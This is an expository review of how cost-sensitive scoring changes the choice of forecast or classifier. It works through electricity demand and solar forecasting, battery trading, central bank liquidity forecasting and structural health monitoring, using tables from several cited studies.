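| Mamba-ProbTSF | Squared error | 4.26% | 44.9% | 14.86% | +177 | 26,600 |
| Mamba-ProbTSF | Quantiles | 3.69% | 36.2% | 14.17% | +355 | 26,700 |
| Mamba-ProbTSF | Quantiles and bias penalty | 3.84% | 64.3% | 17.45% | −326 | 26,600 |
| iTransformer | Squared error | 9.34% | 50.6% | 28.70% | +109 | 29,700 |
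| iTransformer | Quantiles | 10.08% | 21.2% | 13.83% | +1,862 | 28,300 |
| iTransformer | Quantiles and bias penalty | 5.04% | 38.4% | 15.18% | +456 | 27,000 |

Mamba-ProbTSF and S-Mamba with the bias penalty have almost the same MAPE, 3.84% and 3.86%, so someone choosing by MAPE would have no reason to prefer the second. But the first would need a reserve of 17.45% and the second 12.75%. On a forecast of 40,000 MW, those reserves are 6,980 MW and 5,100 MW.

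### Safety from inflated forecasts

The reserve measure can mislead too. The lowest reserve in the table, 7.42%, belongs to a version of PowerMamba with a MAPE of 9.01%. It over-forecasts in 93.8% of hours, by 2,027 MW on average, so its forecasts already contain most of the reserve. Any forecaster could get the same effect by adding a fixed percentage to every forecast. If a model needs a reserve of 17.45%, raising all its forecasts by 17.45% cuts the reserve to zero, but the grid needs just as much capacity as before.

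Hong and Lee use the term "fake safety" for a model that needs less reserve because it over-forecasts demand. Their main example is iTransformer, whose reserve fell from 28.70% to 13.83% when they trained it on quantiles, while its average bias rose from 109 to 1,862 MW and its MAPE got slightly worse. They therefore recommend reporting the bias and the share of hours over-forecast beside the reserve.

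Bias also explains most of the difference in reserve between Mamba-ProbTSF and S-Mamba, which have nearly equal MAPE but average biases 834 MW apart. Judging from PowerMamba's forecasts, which are nearly always too high, the average load appears to have been about 23,000 MW, so the difference in bias is nearly 4% of the load. Raising Mamba-ProbTSF's forecasts to the same average level as S-Mamba's would cut its reserve from 17.45% to about 13.3%, close to S-Mamba's 12.75%.

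The last column of the table makes a similar adjustment for every model, adding the average bias to a load of 23,000 MW and then adding the reserve. On this estimate, the two models need almost the same total capacity, 26,600 and 26,500 MW. The model with the 7.42% reserve needs 26,900 MW, more than most of the others. PowerMamba trained on plain squared error has the lowest total.

MAPE appears to be a better guide to this total than to the reserve alone. The eight versions with a MAPE below 4.5% all need between 26,400 and 27,000 MW, while the two least accurate need 28,300 and 29,700 MW. These totals are rough because they apply a reserve set by the worst hours to an average hour. They also give scheduled and standby megawatts the same cost, so if scheduled power costs more, the inflated forecasts are worse than the totals suggest.

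### Where the bias penalty failed

Hong and Lee's bias penalty applies when the median forecast for 24 hours ahead is above actual demand on average. A second penalty applies when the forecast is above demand too often. Both add to the training loss, so they discourage over-forecasting but don't rule it out.

The penalties worked for iTransformer. Its average bias fell from 1,862 to 456 MW and its MAPE from 10.08% to 5.04%, while its reserve rose only from 13.83% to 15.18%. With the other three models they failed:

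- PowerMamba's bias rose from 480 to 2,027 MW.
- S-Mamba's bias rose slightly, from 405 to 508 MW.
- Mamba-ProbTSF went from over-forecasting by 355 MW to under-forecasting by 326 MW, and its reserve rose from 14.17% to 17.45%.

The third result is possible because the bias penalty applies only to forecasts that are too high. PowerMamba's result is harder to explain, since the penalty should not increase over-forecasting. Hong and Lee say that the right settings differ between models. Another possibility is that the penalty reduced over-forecasting on the training data but not in the test period.

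It is also unclear whether quantile training caused the original inflation. Hong and Lee gave the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles equal weight, and the loss for the median penalizes forecasts that are too high and too low equally, so this training does not favor high forecasts. All four models over-forecast on average even when trained on squared error. Demand in the test period may have been lower than expected from the earlier data. The results also lack margins of error, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

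Both authors work for Gramm AI, a forecasting company, and have an interest in showing that their models perform well. This matters most for their comparison with CAISO's forecasts. They compare PowerMamba's MAPE of 3.68% with CAISO's 4.55%, but PowerMamba's figure covers the whole first experiment, while CAISO's covers nine days of a heat wave in July 2024. A commercial service had a MAPE of 2.65% in the same heat wave. Two of their tables also give different day-ahead MAPEs for the LSTM, 9.99% in one and 6.49% in the other.

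### Market prices and the reliability premium

An operator needs the cost ratio r to choose a forecast that suits the costs. Here, r is the cost of a missing MWh divided by the cost of an unneeded one. Hong and Lee estimated it from California's electricity prices in 2025. They took the average amount by which the real-time price was above the day-ahead price, counting other hours as zero, and divided that by the average amount by which the real-time price was below.

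The cost ratio was between 0.71 and 0.78, depending on the area. At those ratios, the cheapest forecast is between the 41% and 44% quantiles, below the median. A ratio below 1 means real-time power was cheaper on average than day-ahead power, so a buyer who looked only at prices would schedule too little and buy the rest later.

Hong and Lee reject that conclusion for a grid operator. They multiply the price ratio by a reliability premium, κ, of at least 1, and never let the target fall below the median:

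r = κ × price ratio

They don't give a value for the premium κ, although it largely determines the target quantile. With a price ratio of 0.78, the target is the median at a premium of 1.28, the 90% quantile at 11.5, and the 97.5% quantile at 50.

Some premium is reasonable because customers bear most of the cost of a blackout, and the price of electricity doesn't include that cost. An average over a whole year also gives little weight to the few hours when a shortage is likely. In August 2020, buyers in California scheduled too little power even though the grid badly needed it.

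The size of the premium is arbitrary until someone estimates it, which an operator could do from past shortages and the reserves available. As an invented example, suppose an unneeded MWh costs $10 and a missing one costs $7.80 based on prices. If one missing MWh in 1,000 goes unsupplied, at a cost to customers of $10,000, the average cost of a missing MWh rises to $17.80. That gives a premium of 2.3 and a target at the 64% quantile. If one in 100 goes unsupplied, the premium is 13.8 and the target is the 92% quantile.

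Those reserves also weaken the case for a high target. If the operator already holds enough spare capacity for a bad day, few forecast errors end in a blackout, and building the same margin into the forecast means paying for it twice. Hong and Lee also tried a second estimate, using only the hours in which CAISO's forecast had been too low or too high. In the one area where they could calculate it, the ratio was 0.26, which put the target at the 20% quantile. They regard this method as unstable, but its result does not support a premium based on prices.

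Writing κ down at least lets other people see and question the choice. *Application-Driven Learning* notes that some grid operators already add a bias to their demand forecasts through ad hoc procedures outside the market.

### Solar supply, where over-forecasting is the costly error

A grid runs short if demand is higher than forecast or supply is lower. For solar power, the expensive error is therefore usually forecasting too much. A model that tends to forecast low values raises the risk of a shortage when used for demand but reduces it when used for supply.

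In *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting*, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of forecasting the output of a small solar array at a charging station in Southampton, England. They assumed that the station commits to an output for each hour of the next day and pays three times as much for each unit it fails to deliver as for each unit it produces beyond the commitment. The cost ratio r is therefore 1/3, so the cheapest commitment is the 25% quantile.

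The table shows the three leading models when the researchers assigned days to the training and test sets at random. Costs are per unit of energy delivered.

| Model | Root mean squared error (watts) | Cost with equal penalties | Cost with triple penalty for over-forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of five models | 139.9 | 0.316 | 0.668 |
| Gradient boosting | 148.6 | 0.309 | 0.618 |
| Gradient boosting, scaled by sunlight | 150.4 | 0.314 | 0.587 |

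A different method does best on each score. The combination has the lowest squared error of all ten methods, ordinary gradient boosting has the lowest cost with equal penalties, and the version that predicts output relative to sunlight has the lowest cost with the triple penalty. Someone who chose the combination for its squared error would pay 14% more than necessary. When Dehghan and colleagues tested the models on later periods, the version that predicts output relative to sunlight again had the lowest cost with the triple penalty, although a different combination of models had the lowest squared error.

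As in California, much of the difference comes from bias. Judging from the two cost columns, the combination's forecasts were too high by about 4% of the energy delivered, while the sunlight-scaled model's were about 4% too low. Lowering the combination's forecasts might restore its lead. The test used weather data recorded after the event and left out the station's battery and charging demand, both of which would change the cost of an error.

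Over-forecasting supply can be much more expensive on a national scale. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (2026) examines Brazil, which gets much of its electricity from hydropower. In 2,000 simulations, average five-year operating costs were about seven times as high when the operator planned with optimistic forecasts of water flowing into reservoirs as under the alternative policy. The operator turned to other power stations too late, then had to use the most expensive ones and cut off customers.

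The cost of an error also depends on how easily a site can get power from elsewhere. In *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty*, Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues (2026) forecast demand and solar output for a small experimental grid in Milan. They trained one set of models for accuracy and another to lower the grid's operating cost. The second set had larger forecast errors but lowered costs by 3.78%. When they restricted the connection to the main grid, the saving rose to 30.60%, because a site that can't import enough power has to cut demand if it has forecast too little.

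### Batteries and the timing of prices

For a battery that trades electricity, the direction of an error may hardly matter. The owner makes money by charging when power is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, so the price forecast mainly has to put the hours in the right order. A forecast that is €10 too high in every hour has a large error but still ranks the hours correctly.

Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, give an example of two price forecasts with identical average errors, one of which earns €24.68 and the other €0.16. They then tested 192 forecasts of German day-ahead prices from 2020 to 2024, using two simulated batteries that completed one cycle a day, one taking an hour to charge fully and the other three. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and profit. For every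 measure except the second, lower values are better, so a correlation close to −1 indicates a useful measure.

| Measure | One-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | −0.17 | −0.37 |
| Correlation between forecast and actual prices within each day | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Price lost by picking the wrong cheapest and dearest hours | −0.96 | −0.90 |

Root mean squared error did about as badly as mean absolute error, with correlations of −0.17 and −0.35. The last measure does so well partly because the one-hour battery trades in exactly the hours that the forecast picks, so the measure nearly calculates the battery's lost profit directly. The within-day correlation is a more independent test, and it was still a far better guide than average error.

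The choice of forecast had a moderate effect on profit. In 2024, the one-hour battery earned €102.57 a day per MWh traded with the best forecast, €83.38 with the worst, and €94.37 on average across all the forecasts. Choosing a forecast at random would therefore have cost, on average, about 8% of the best available profit.

### Where the accuracy ranking held

Koponen and colleagues found little conflict between forecast accuracy and savings from home batteries. They simulated 500 Finnish customers, each with a 6 kWh battery and a bill that depended partly on the highest hourly demand each month. For each customer, they took one real load forecast and scaled its errors in steps from zero to double their actual size. Savings fell as the errors grew, and mean absolute error predicted the savings about as well as root mean squared error did.

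However, this design could not reveal much disagreement between scores. If one forecast's errors are all 20% larger than another's, every common score ranks it lower. Real models also differ in the timing and direction of their errors.

Koponen and colleagues also estimated what load forecast errors cost a supplier in the Nordic market. They generated 200 random four-year sequences of errors and priced them at actual balancing prices. The cost varied widely between sequences because most of it came from errors during a few price peaks. On average, it grew with the square of the error as long as the error was small compared with the supplier's other errors. If those have a standard deviation of 3 MW, adding an independent error of 1 MW raises the total standard deviation to 3.16 MW, and adding one of 2 MW raises it to 3.61 MW. They conclude that squared error suits this case better than MAPE,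 though the choice has little effect on cost, since a good model's errors cost only €0.53 per house per year.

In a competition run by the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society and Monash University, entrants forecast the demand of six university buildings and the output of six solar installations for every 15 minutes of November 2020. They used the forecasts to schedule classes and batteries at the lowest cost. The bill included a charge based on the square of the month's highest load, so a single missed peak could be expensive. In *How to predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics* (2022), Abolghasemi and Bean, who had both competed, ran six entries and two new models through the same scheduling program.

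| Forecast | Mean absolute error (kW) | Average under-forecast | Average over-forecast | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBM2 (new) | 59 | 17 | 42 | 34,216 |
| LGBM_Opt (new) | 68 | 57 | 10 | 34,233 |
| SZU | 68 | 58 | 10 | 35,040 |
| Bean | 78 | 71 | 7 | 34,252 |
| Abolghasemi | 82 | 73 | 10 | 35,003 |
| EVERGi | 90 | 85 | 4 | 34,282 |
| Stratigakos | 94 | 88 | 6 | 35,101 |
| FRESNO | 102 | 96 | 6 | 35,464 |

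The most accurate forecast had the lowest cost and the least accurate had the highest, but error predicted cost less reliably for the forecasts in between. SZU tied for the second-lowest error but ranked sixth on cost, while EVERGi ranked sixth on error and fourth on cost.

Abolghasemi and Bean report a correlation of 0.90 between mean absolute error and cost. That figure includes a perfect forecast, with no error and a cost of $32,494, which is far from all the others. Among the eight real forecasts, the correlation is about 0.6. The scheduling program also usually stopped before finding the best schedule, so the costs could be as much as 3% to 10% above the minimum, while the cheapest and most expensive forecasts differ by only 3.6%.

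Under-forecasts had a correlation of 0.80 with cost and over-forecasts 0.08, again including the perfect forecast. This is consistent with the peak charge, because a scheduler given a forecast that is too low may add classes or battery charging to an hour that is already busy. But when Abolghasemi and Bean made forecasts by raising or lowering the actual load by 50% throughout the month, the over-forecast led to a cost of $36,338 and the under-forecast to $34,204. A forecast that is too low by the same percentage in every hour still has its peaks at the right hours, so the scheduler can avoid them.

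## Liquidity forecasting: shortfalls and idle cash

Liquidity is money available for payments now. A bank or a company, like an electricity supplier, has to meet its obligations on time, and having enough money a day later may not help. Central banks forecast liquidity to decide how much money to supply to the banking system. Commercial banks forecast it to cover their payments, and companies and investment funds do so to avoid running out of cash or holding too much.

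### What a central bank forecasts

Reserves are the balances that commercial banks hold at the central bank. They fall when people withdraw banknotes or pay taxes into the government's account at the central bank, and rise when the government pays salaries or the central bank buys foreign currency. Chen, Kourentzes and colleagues, in *Liquidity Forecasting—Part II*, a chapter of a handbook from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), combine these influences as

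net supply = net foreign assets − currency in circulation − government balance

The central bank forecasts net supply, compares it with what banks need to hold, and lends or absorbs the difference. If it over-forecasts supply, banks are short of reserves and bid up the overnight interest rate. If it under-forecasts supply, the rate falls, banks lend less to each other and their interest margins shrink.

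Many central banks limit these costs by lending to banks that are short at the end of the day and taking deposits from banks with a surplus. According to *Guatemala The Statistical Component of Liquidity Forecasting* (Gallardo, Veyrune and Chen, 2024), Colombia's central bank lends at one percentage point above its policy rate and pays one point below it on deposits. If the market rate equals the policy rate, being a peso short costs a bank as much as holding a spare one, so the cost ratio r (here the cost of a unit short divided by the cost of a unit too many) is 1. Mexico's central bank pays nothing on positive balances and charges twice the market rate on overdrafts. With a market rate of 11.25%, a bank forgoes 11.25% a year on a spare peso and pays 11.25 points more on an overdrawn one than it would to borrow in the market, so r is again 1.

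The central bank's own cost ratio may differ because it wants to keep the market rate on target. In *Liquidity Forecasting—Part I*, Lattie, Barbakadze and colleagues describe floor systems, in which the central bank supplies more reserves than banks need and the market rate stays at the deposit rate. A further surplus hardly moves the rate, but a large enough shortage raises it. Some central banks instead keep banks short of reserves, so the market rate stays at the lending rate and an unexpected surplus is the greater problem. Mexico's central bank also prefers a small daily shortage, because banks then have to borrow from it at a rate it can influence. If banks have a surplus, they can keep the money, which pushes the market rate down.

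### Where the cost of a shortfall jumps

Commercial banks also face limits beyond which a shortfall becomes much more expensive. In Guatemala, a bank must hold reserves each day worth 14.6% of that day's deposits, so it doesn't know the exact requirement until the day ends. If customers unexpectedly move 100 million quetzals to other banks, its reserves fall by 100 million but its requirement falls by only 14.6 million, which reduces its margin over the requirement by 85.4 million.

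Guatemalan banks may miss their reserve requirement on up to 14 days a month, as long as the total shortfall stays within a limit. A bank with an average requirement of 100 million could be short by 20 million on each of 14 days without breaking the rule, but the same shortfall on a fifteenth day would break it. A bank that has used up its reserves and has no collateral to borrow against also can't send a payment, even if it is short by only a small amount.

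A company with a small cash shortfall usually pays overdraft interest, while surplus cash could have earned a return elsewhere or repaid debt. The cost jumps when the company reaches its overdraft limit and can't pay its staff or suppliers. An investment fund needs cash to pay investors who withdraw their money. If it has too little, it must borrow or sell investments quickly, perhaps at a poor price, and its cost jumps if it can't pay those investors on time. If it has too much, its investors miss out on returns.

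### The IMF handbook's advice and its rule of thumb

The statistical chapter of the IMF handbook is undated, but it cites the report on Guatemala, which came out in January 2024, so this edition dates from 2024 or later. The 2022 in its web address seems to come from the handbook's landing page (*Monetary and Capital Markets Department*, 2022), where the IMF adds chapters as it finishes them. The landing page listed the chapter in May 2026.

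Chen and colleagues point out that most central banks plan on the mean forecast, which assumes that supplying too little has the same consequences as supplying too much. They consider unequal costs more realistic, and advise central banks to forecast the whole distribution and plan on the percentile that reflects their risk preference. With r = 4, for example, a central bank would plan on the 20th percentile of net supply, so that reserves fall short of its plan only one day in five.

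Their rule of thumb for choosing a model is less helpful to such a bank. For forecasts of the mean, they tell analysts to compare root mean squared error (RMSE) first, then mean absolute error (MAE) if there is no clear winner, and finally the average error. For forecasts of the whole distribution, they put the mean interval score first. They mention pinball loss, which can weight forecasts that are too high or too low by their different costs, but leave it out of both rules and the toolkit's standard report. RMSE is reasonable for a bank that plans on the mean, but a bank that follows the advice to use a percentile instead gets no score for it in the standard report.

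Chen and colleagues suggest MAE because liquidity shocks are hard to forecast and unrepresentative of normal conditions, and MAE is less sensitive to them. But shortages may cost most on the days when these shocks occur. Suppose model A is wrong by 100 million on 19 days and by 1,000 million on the twentieth, while model B is wrong by 150 million every day. Model A has the lower MAE, 145 million against 150 million, but its RMSE is 244 million against model B's 150 million. If banks have 500 million to spare, only model A's error on the twentieth day could leave them unable to pay.

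MAE's robustness is useful if no model could have predicted the shock, since luck on one day shouldn't decide the comparison. It is a drawback if one model handles shocks better than another.

The handbook's statistical test gives shock days even less influence. It ranks the models by error on each forecast date and averages the ranks, ignoring how far apart the errors are. Model A would rank first on 19 of the 20 days and easily get the best average rank. If the test finds no clear difference between the leading models, Chen and colleagues advise choosing the simplest.

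### Guatemala: small errors in the expensive direction

An IMF mission used this toolkit at Guatemala's central bank in June 2023. For total liquidity two weeks ahead, one model had the lowest RMSE and another had the lowest MAE. Gallardo and colleagues suggest that the model with the lowest MAE made a few extreme forecasts.

The paper also compares four ways of forecasting a total. The bottom-up method adds up forecasts of the components, while the unreconciled method forecasts the total directly. OLS and MinT adjust the forecasts of the components and the total so that the components add up to the total.

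The published errors make it possible to separate shortages from surpluses, assuming that the average error is the actual value minus the forecast, as in the handbook:

average shortage = (MAE − average error) ÷ 2

average surplus = (MAE + average error) ÷ 2

The table shows the results in millions of quetzals, with an illustrative cost ratio of 5.

| Horizon | Method | RMSE | MAE | Average shortage | Average surplus | Cost at r = 5 |
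|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Bottom-up | 1,815 | 1,379 | 747 | 632 | 4,365 |
| One week | OLS | 1,874 | 1,462 | 698 | 763 | 4,255 |
| One week | Unreconciled | 1,960 | 1,554 | 722 | 832 | 4,441 |
| One week | MinT | 2,136 | 1,705 | 779 | 925 | 4,822 |
| Four weeks | Bottom-up | 2,732 | 2,245 | 1,398 | 847 | 7,837 |
| Four weeks | OLS | 2,598 | 2,166 | 1,111 | 1,055 | 6,612 |
| Four weeks | Unreconciled | 2,688 | 2,210 | 1,139 | 1,072 | 6,765 |
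| Four weeks | MinT | 2,952 | 2,383 | 1,048 | 1,335 | 6,576 |

Gallardo and colleagues recommend the bottom-up method one week ahead, where it has the lowest RMSE and MAE. But its forecasts are too high on average, and OLS becomes cheaper once a shortage costs more than 2.7 times as much as a surplus. Four weeks ahead, MinT has the largest errors on both scores but becomes the cheapest method once that ratio is above 4.4.

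At r = 5, choosing the cheapest method instead of the most accurate one saves only 2.5% at one week and 0.5% at four. MinT's advantage also comes from its bias, since its four-week forecasts are 286 million too low on average. A central bank worried about shortages would probably do better to keep the more accurate OLS method and plan on a lower percentile of its forecasts. The real costs would be lower than these figures, because the central bank updates its forecasts every day and can correct an error before the four weeks end.

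The handbook's example, which also uses Guatemalan data, shows that several scores can give little guidance without a cost ratio. OLS was best on RMSE and MAE, MinT had the least bias, and the unreconciled forecasts had the best interval score. The method marked as selected was another one, which was not best on any of the four scores.

### An error in the interval score

The mean interval score rates a forecast range, such as one meant to contain 95% of outcomes. It adds the width of the range to a penalty for any outcome outside it:

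score = width + (2/α) × distance outside the range

A lower score is better, so a forecaster gains by narrowing the range only if few outcomes then fall outside it. Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (technical report 2005, journal article 2007) defines the score, and the documentation for *interval_score* in the Python library scoringrules repeats the definition. In it, α is the share of outcomes expected to fall outside the range. For a 95% range, α is 0.05, so the penalty is 2/0.05, or 40, for each unit by which an outcome falls outside the range.

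Chen and colleagues give the same formula but define α as the confidence level, "e.g., 95 percent". With α = 0.95, the penalty is only about 2.1 per unit. The table shows the effect for forecasts with normally distributed errors and an error standard deviation of 1,000 million.

| Range around the forecast | Outcomes covered | Expected score, α = 0.05 | Expected score, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
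| ±1,960 million | 95% | 4,676 | 3,960 |
| ±980 million | 67% | 8,883 | 2,324 |

With the correct α of 0.05, the accurate 95% range scores much better than a range half as wide. With α wrongly set to 0.95, the narrower range scores better, although a third of outcomes fall outside it. An even narrower range would score better still. Raising the upper end by one unit adds 1 to the score, where lower is better, and subtracts 2/α whenever the outcome is above the range. The best upper end therefore leaves a probability of α/2 above it. With α = 0.95, that probability is 47.5% at each end, so the range with the best score covers only 5% of outcomes.

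The IMF's software may well use 0.05, in which case the mistake affects only people who write their own code from the printed definition. Even when calculated correctly, the score penalises unexpected shortages and surpluses equally, so it can't replace a score based on the central bank's own cost ratio.

### A study in which accuracy saved money

Salas-Molina, Martin and colleagues (2016) found that better forecasts lowered the cost of managing company cash, in *Empowering cash managers to achieve cost savings by improving predictive accuracy*. They used daily cash flows from two Spanish textile companies, covering 2,717 and 1,218 working days. They trained four types of model on at least the first 65% of each series and forecast up to 100 days ahead. The best model cut mean squared error by 32% for the first company and 7% for the second, compared with always forecasting the historical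 average.

They then simulated a policy that moves money in or out of the account when the balance reaches a limit. For low, medium and high risk, they set the lower limit so that 5%, 10% or 15% of daily cash flows could overdraw the account. An overdraft cost 30% a year, idle cash cost 10% to 20% in lost returns, and each transfer cost €1 to €5. The table gives the average daily saving from using the best model instead of the historical average.

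| Company and conditions | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company, likely costs | €182 (64%) | €1,398 (72%) | €2,034 (54%) |
| First company, overdraft at 10%, 20% or 40% | €141 (54%) | €1,088 (71%) | €1,583 (54%) |
| First company, with random shocks | €58 (8%) | €1,219 (45%) | €1,798 (38%) |
| Second company, likely costs | €135 (51%) | €479 (52%) | €686 (44%) |
| Second company, overdraft at 10%, 20% or 40% | €105 (47%) | €372 (51%) | €534 (44%) |
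| Second company, with random shocks | €71 (15%) | €355 (30%) | €545 (28%) |

Salas-Molina and colleagues concluded that realistic cost structures have "little influence" on the savings, which is true of most of the percentages but not of the amounts in euros. When they varied the overdraft rate, its average fell from 30% to 23.3%, a drop of 22%, and all six savings in euros also fell by 22% or 23%. Almost all the savings must therefore have come from smaller overdrafts, so the cost of a shortfall largely determined what a better forecast was worth.

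The range of costs was also narrow. With an overdraft rate of 30% and idle cash at 10% to 20%, r is between 1.5 and 3, and the cheapest quantile is between 60% and 75%. The simulation had no overdraft limit, so the cost of a shortfall never jumped. The researchers also capped cash flows at five standard deviations before training the models, which removed the most extreme values.

The size of the savings is hard to apply to a real company. At 30% annual interest, saving €2,034 a day means reducing the average overdraft by about €2.5 million, which is 26 times the standard deviation of the first company's daily cash flow. Errors may have built up over the 100-day forecasts, whereas a manager who checks the balance every morning would correct them much sooner.

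The study shows that a good forecast can be worth more than a poor one. It doesn't show whether the most accurate of several good models is the best choice, because it reports savings only for the most accurate model in each dataset. For the second company, three models had error ratios between 0.93 and 0.96, and the most accurate of them might not have been the cheapest to use.

Salas-Molina and colleagues also created artificial forecasts by adding random errors of different sizes to the actual cash flows. Savings rose almost in proportion to accuracy, except at low risk, where they levelled off. The added errors were symmetric and averaged zero, so the test didn't cover cases where one model tends to forecast too much cash and another too little.

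### How recent studies choose their models

Some recent studies still leave these costs out. *Forecasting Banking System Liquidity Using Payment System Data in Uzbekistan* (Makhmudov, 2025) compares models for the country's central bank, with ten-day totals of cash transactions as the main example. Its main criterion is a composite score that gives two-thirds of the weight to MAPE and one-sixth each to R² (the share of variation a model explains) and Theil's U (another measure of relative error). None of the three measures distinguishes the cost of a shortage from that of a surplus.

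The choice of score affected which model looked best even without prices on the errors. Makhmudov preferred a combination of three models to the best single model, SARIMA (a seasonal time-series model), because its MAPE was lower, at 16.6% against 17.5%. But SARIMA had the higher R², at 0.78 against 0.66. If both R² figures come from the same test period, the combination's mean squared error was about 52% higher, so SARIMA would have ranked first under the IMF's rule of comparing RMSE first. SARIMA also did better on Theil's U, but the combination's reported U is inconsistent with its R², so one of the two may be wrong.

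Makhmudov also calculated 95% ranges for the forecasts, because policymakers need to know how uncertain the forecasts are. The comparison tables give scores only for the single-value forecasts.

*Portfolio Cash Liquidity Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Takács, 2025) forecasts the next day's cash for 44 European investment funds from daily 2024 data. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had the lowest error and explained the most variation, especially for funds that invest in shares. Takács presents the forecasts as a way to meet withdrawals and allocate cash more effectively, but the published summary compares the models only by error and explained variation, without including the costs of failed withdrawals, hurried sales or idle cash.

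## Structural monitoring: missed damage and false alarms

Structural health monitoring uses permanently installed sensors to look for damage in bridges, ships, aircraft and wind turbines. A missed crack can end in a collapse, and a bridge's owner may not learn for years that the system missed it. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary inspection, repair or closure.

### From sensors to a decision

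Damage usually makes a structure less stiff, which changes how it vibrates and how much it stretches under load. Accelerometers on a bridge record its vibrations, and software extracts the natural frequencies, the rates at which the bridge tends to vibrate. Strain gauges on a ship's hull or a steel truss measure how much the metal stretches. A classifier then compares the readings with examples from healthy and damaged structures and estimates the probability of each condition.

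The readings also change when nothing is wrong. Kamariotis, Chatzi and Straub point out in *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring* (2022) that temperature alters a bridge's stiffness, which often changes its natural frequencies more than significant damage does.

Hughes, Gardner and Worden (2023), in *Towards risk-informed PBSHM*, describe how an alert leads to an action. Engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that would make the whole structure fail. For an offshore turbine, the branches might include tower failure and the loss of a blade. A transition model gives the probability that each part will get worse, stay the same or recover under each possible action. The engineers also assign a utility, a number for how good or bad something is, to every failure and every action. The manager can then choose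 to carry on, inspect, repair or close the structure, depending on which option has the highest expected utility.

According to Kamariotis and colleagues, a manager may have hours for this after a flood or an earthquake, days or months if damage is growing fast, and years if the problem is corrosion.

### Why accuracy says little

Most structures are undamaged for most of their lives, so nearly all monitoring data come from healthy ones. The Z24, a Swiss highway bridge, is unusual because researchers monitored it for 12 months before its demolition and deliberately damaged it near the end. Even so, only 457 of its 3,932 readings came from the damaged bridge. A system that never reported damage would therefore have been 88% accurate, and its accuracy would be higher on an ordinary bridge.

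In *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support*, Hughes, Bull and colleagues (2022) used the Z24 data to judge classifiers by the maintenance decisions they led to. They assigned a utility of 10 to an undamaged bridge, −50 to one with incipient damage and −1,000 to one with advanced damage. A repair had a utility of −100 and succeeded 99% of the time. Without a repair, an undamaged bridge had a 1.5% chance of incipient damage and a 0.5% chance of advanced damage at the next step, and incipient damage had a 20% chance of becoming advanced.

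We can use these figures to calculate how harmful each mistake is. For example, leaving incipient damage alone has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × (−1,000) = −240.

| Condition now | Do nothing | Repair | Loss from the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 4 | −90 | 94 |
| Incipient damage | −240 | −91 | 149 |
| Advanced damage | −1,000 | −100 | 900 |

The first row uses the probabilities for normal weather. The published probabilities for cold weather add up to 1.18, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

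The cost ratio r is therefore about 1.6 for incipient damage and 9.6 for advanced damage, so no single value fits this bridge. If a manager could only repair or do nothing, repairing would be worthwhile once the probability of incipient damage passed 39%, or the probability of advanced damage passed 9%.

The manager's third option is to inspect the bridge first, at a cost of 30. If the bridge is either undamaged or in an advanced state of damage, inspecting first is the best choice when the probability of damage is between about 3% and 68%. Below that range the manager should leave the bridge alone, and above it repair the bridge without paying for an inspection. A classifier can therefore be useful even when it is uncertain, as long as its probabilities put the bridge in the right range.

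*Quantifying the value of information transfer in population-based SHM* (Hughes, Poole and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler scheme, in which a correct prediction earns 5 points, a false positive loses 10 and a false negative loses 50. Each mistake also forfeits the 5 points for a correct prediction, so a miss scores 55 points lower than a correct prediction and a false alarm scores 15 lower. This makes r about 3.7, although the ratio of the two losses is 5.

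### Judging classifiers by their decisions

In the Z24 study, the computer triggered an inspection whenever the expected value of knowing the bridge's true condition exceeded the inspection's cost. Each inspection gave the classifier a new labelled example. The researchers compared a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the readings from each condition with a bell-shaped distribution, with two relevance vector machines, which learn only the boundaries between conditions. The researchers repeated the process 1,000 times with different starting data.

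The relevance vector machines had lower F1 scores, levelling off at about 0.6, but led to better decisions and needed fewer inspections on average. They had trouble telling incipient damage from advanced damage, which lowered their F1 but did not affect the decisions, because both call for a repair. Someone choosing by F1 would have picked the classifier that was worse for maintenance.

However, Hughes and colleagues scored decisions by the share that were right, which again treats all mistakes alike. By their own utilities, failing to repair advanced damage loses nearly ten times as much utility as an unnecessary repair. The reversal shows the benefit of ignoring distinctions that don't affect the action, but a comparison of total utility might have ranked the classifiers differently. The two scores agreed in other tests: the relevance vector machines did better on both with an artificial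 dataset, and two attempts to improve the mixture model with unlabelled Z24 data made it worse on both.

### Corrosion models: fit and failure probability

A model can explain the sensor readings well and still give a poor estimate of the danger. Silionis and Anyfantis (2024), in *On decision-theoretic model assessment for structural deterioration monitoring*, tested this on a small steel specimen. They bent it in salt water for about 20 hours, sped up the corrosion with an electric current, and measured the strain with a single gauge. A scan afterwards showed the metal had thinned most around the edges of the exposed area.

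Silionis and Anyfantis compared five models. The simplest was a one-line formula for a bent beam, which assumes that the whole specimen thins evenly. Two finite element models, which divide the specimen into many small pieces, assumed thinning only in the exposed area. Two others used the scan to vary the thinning across that area, and the more detailed of these served as the reference. The researchers scored each model on its fit to the strain data and on how closely its estimated probability of failure matched the reference. They defined failure as the highest stress in the steel exceeding its yield strength, the stress at which it starts to deform permanently.

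When the models estimated how much metal had been lost, all five fitted the data almost perfectly. A user judging by fit alone would therefore choose the beam formula, which needs the least computing. The scores on failure probability were much lower, and the finite element models did modestly better than the beam formula. Silionis and Anyfantis think that this gain may not justify the extra computing, so an owner on a tight budget might choose the formula whichever score they used.

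The models tied because each could reproduce the strain at one gauge by adjusting the amount of thinning. But failure depends on the highest stress anywhere in the specimen, which the gauge doesn't measure. Fit was more informative when the researchers used early readings to forecast later ones, because the forecasts exposed a corrosion curve that levelled off too soon.

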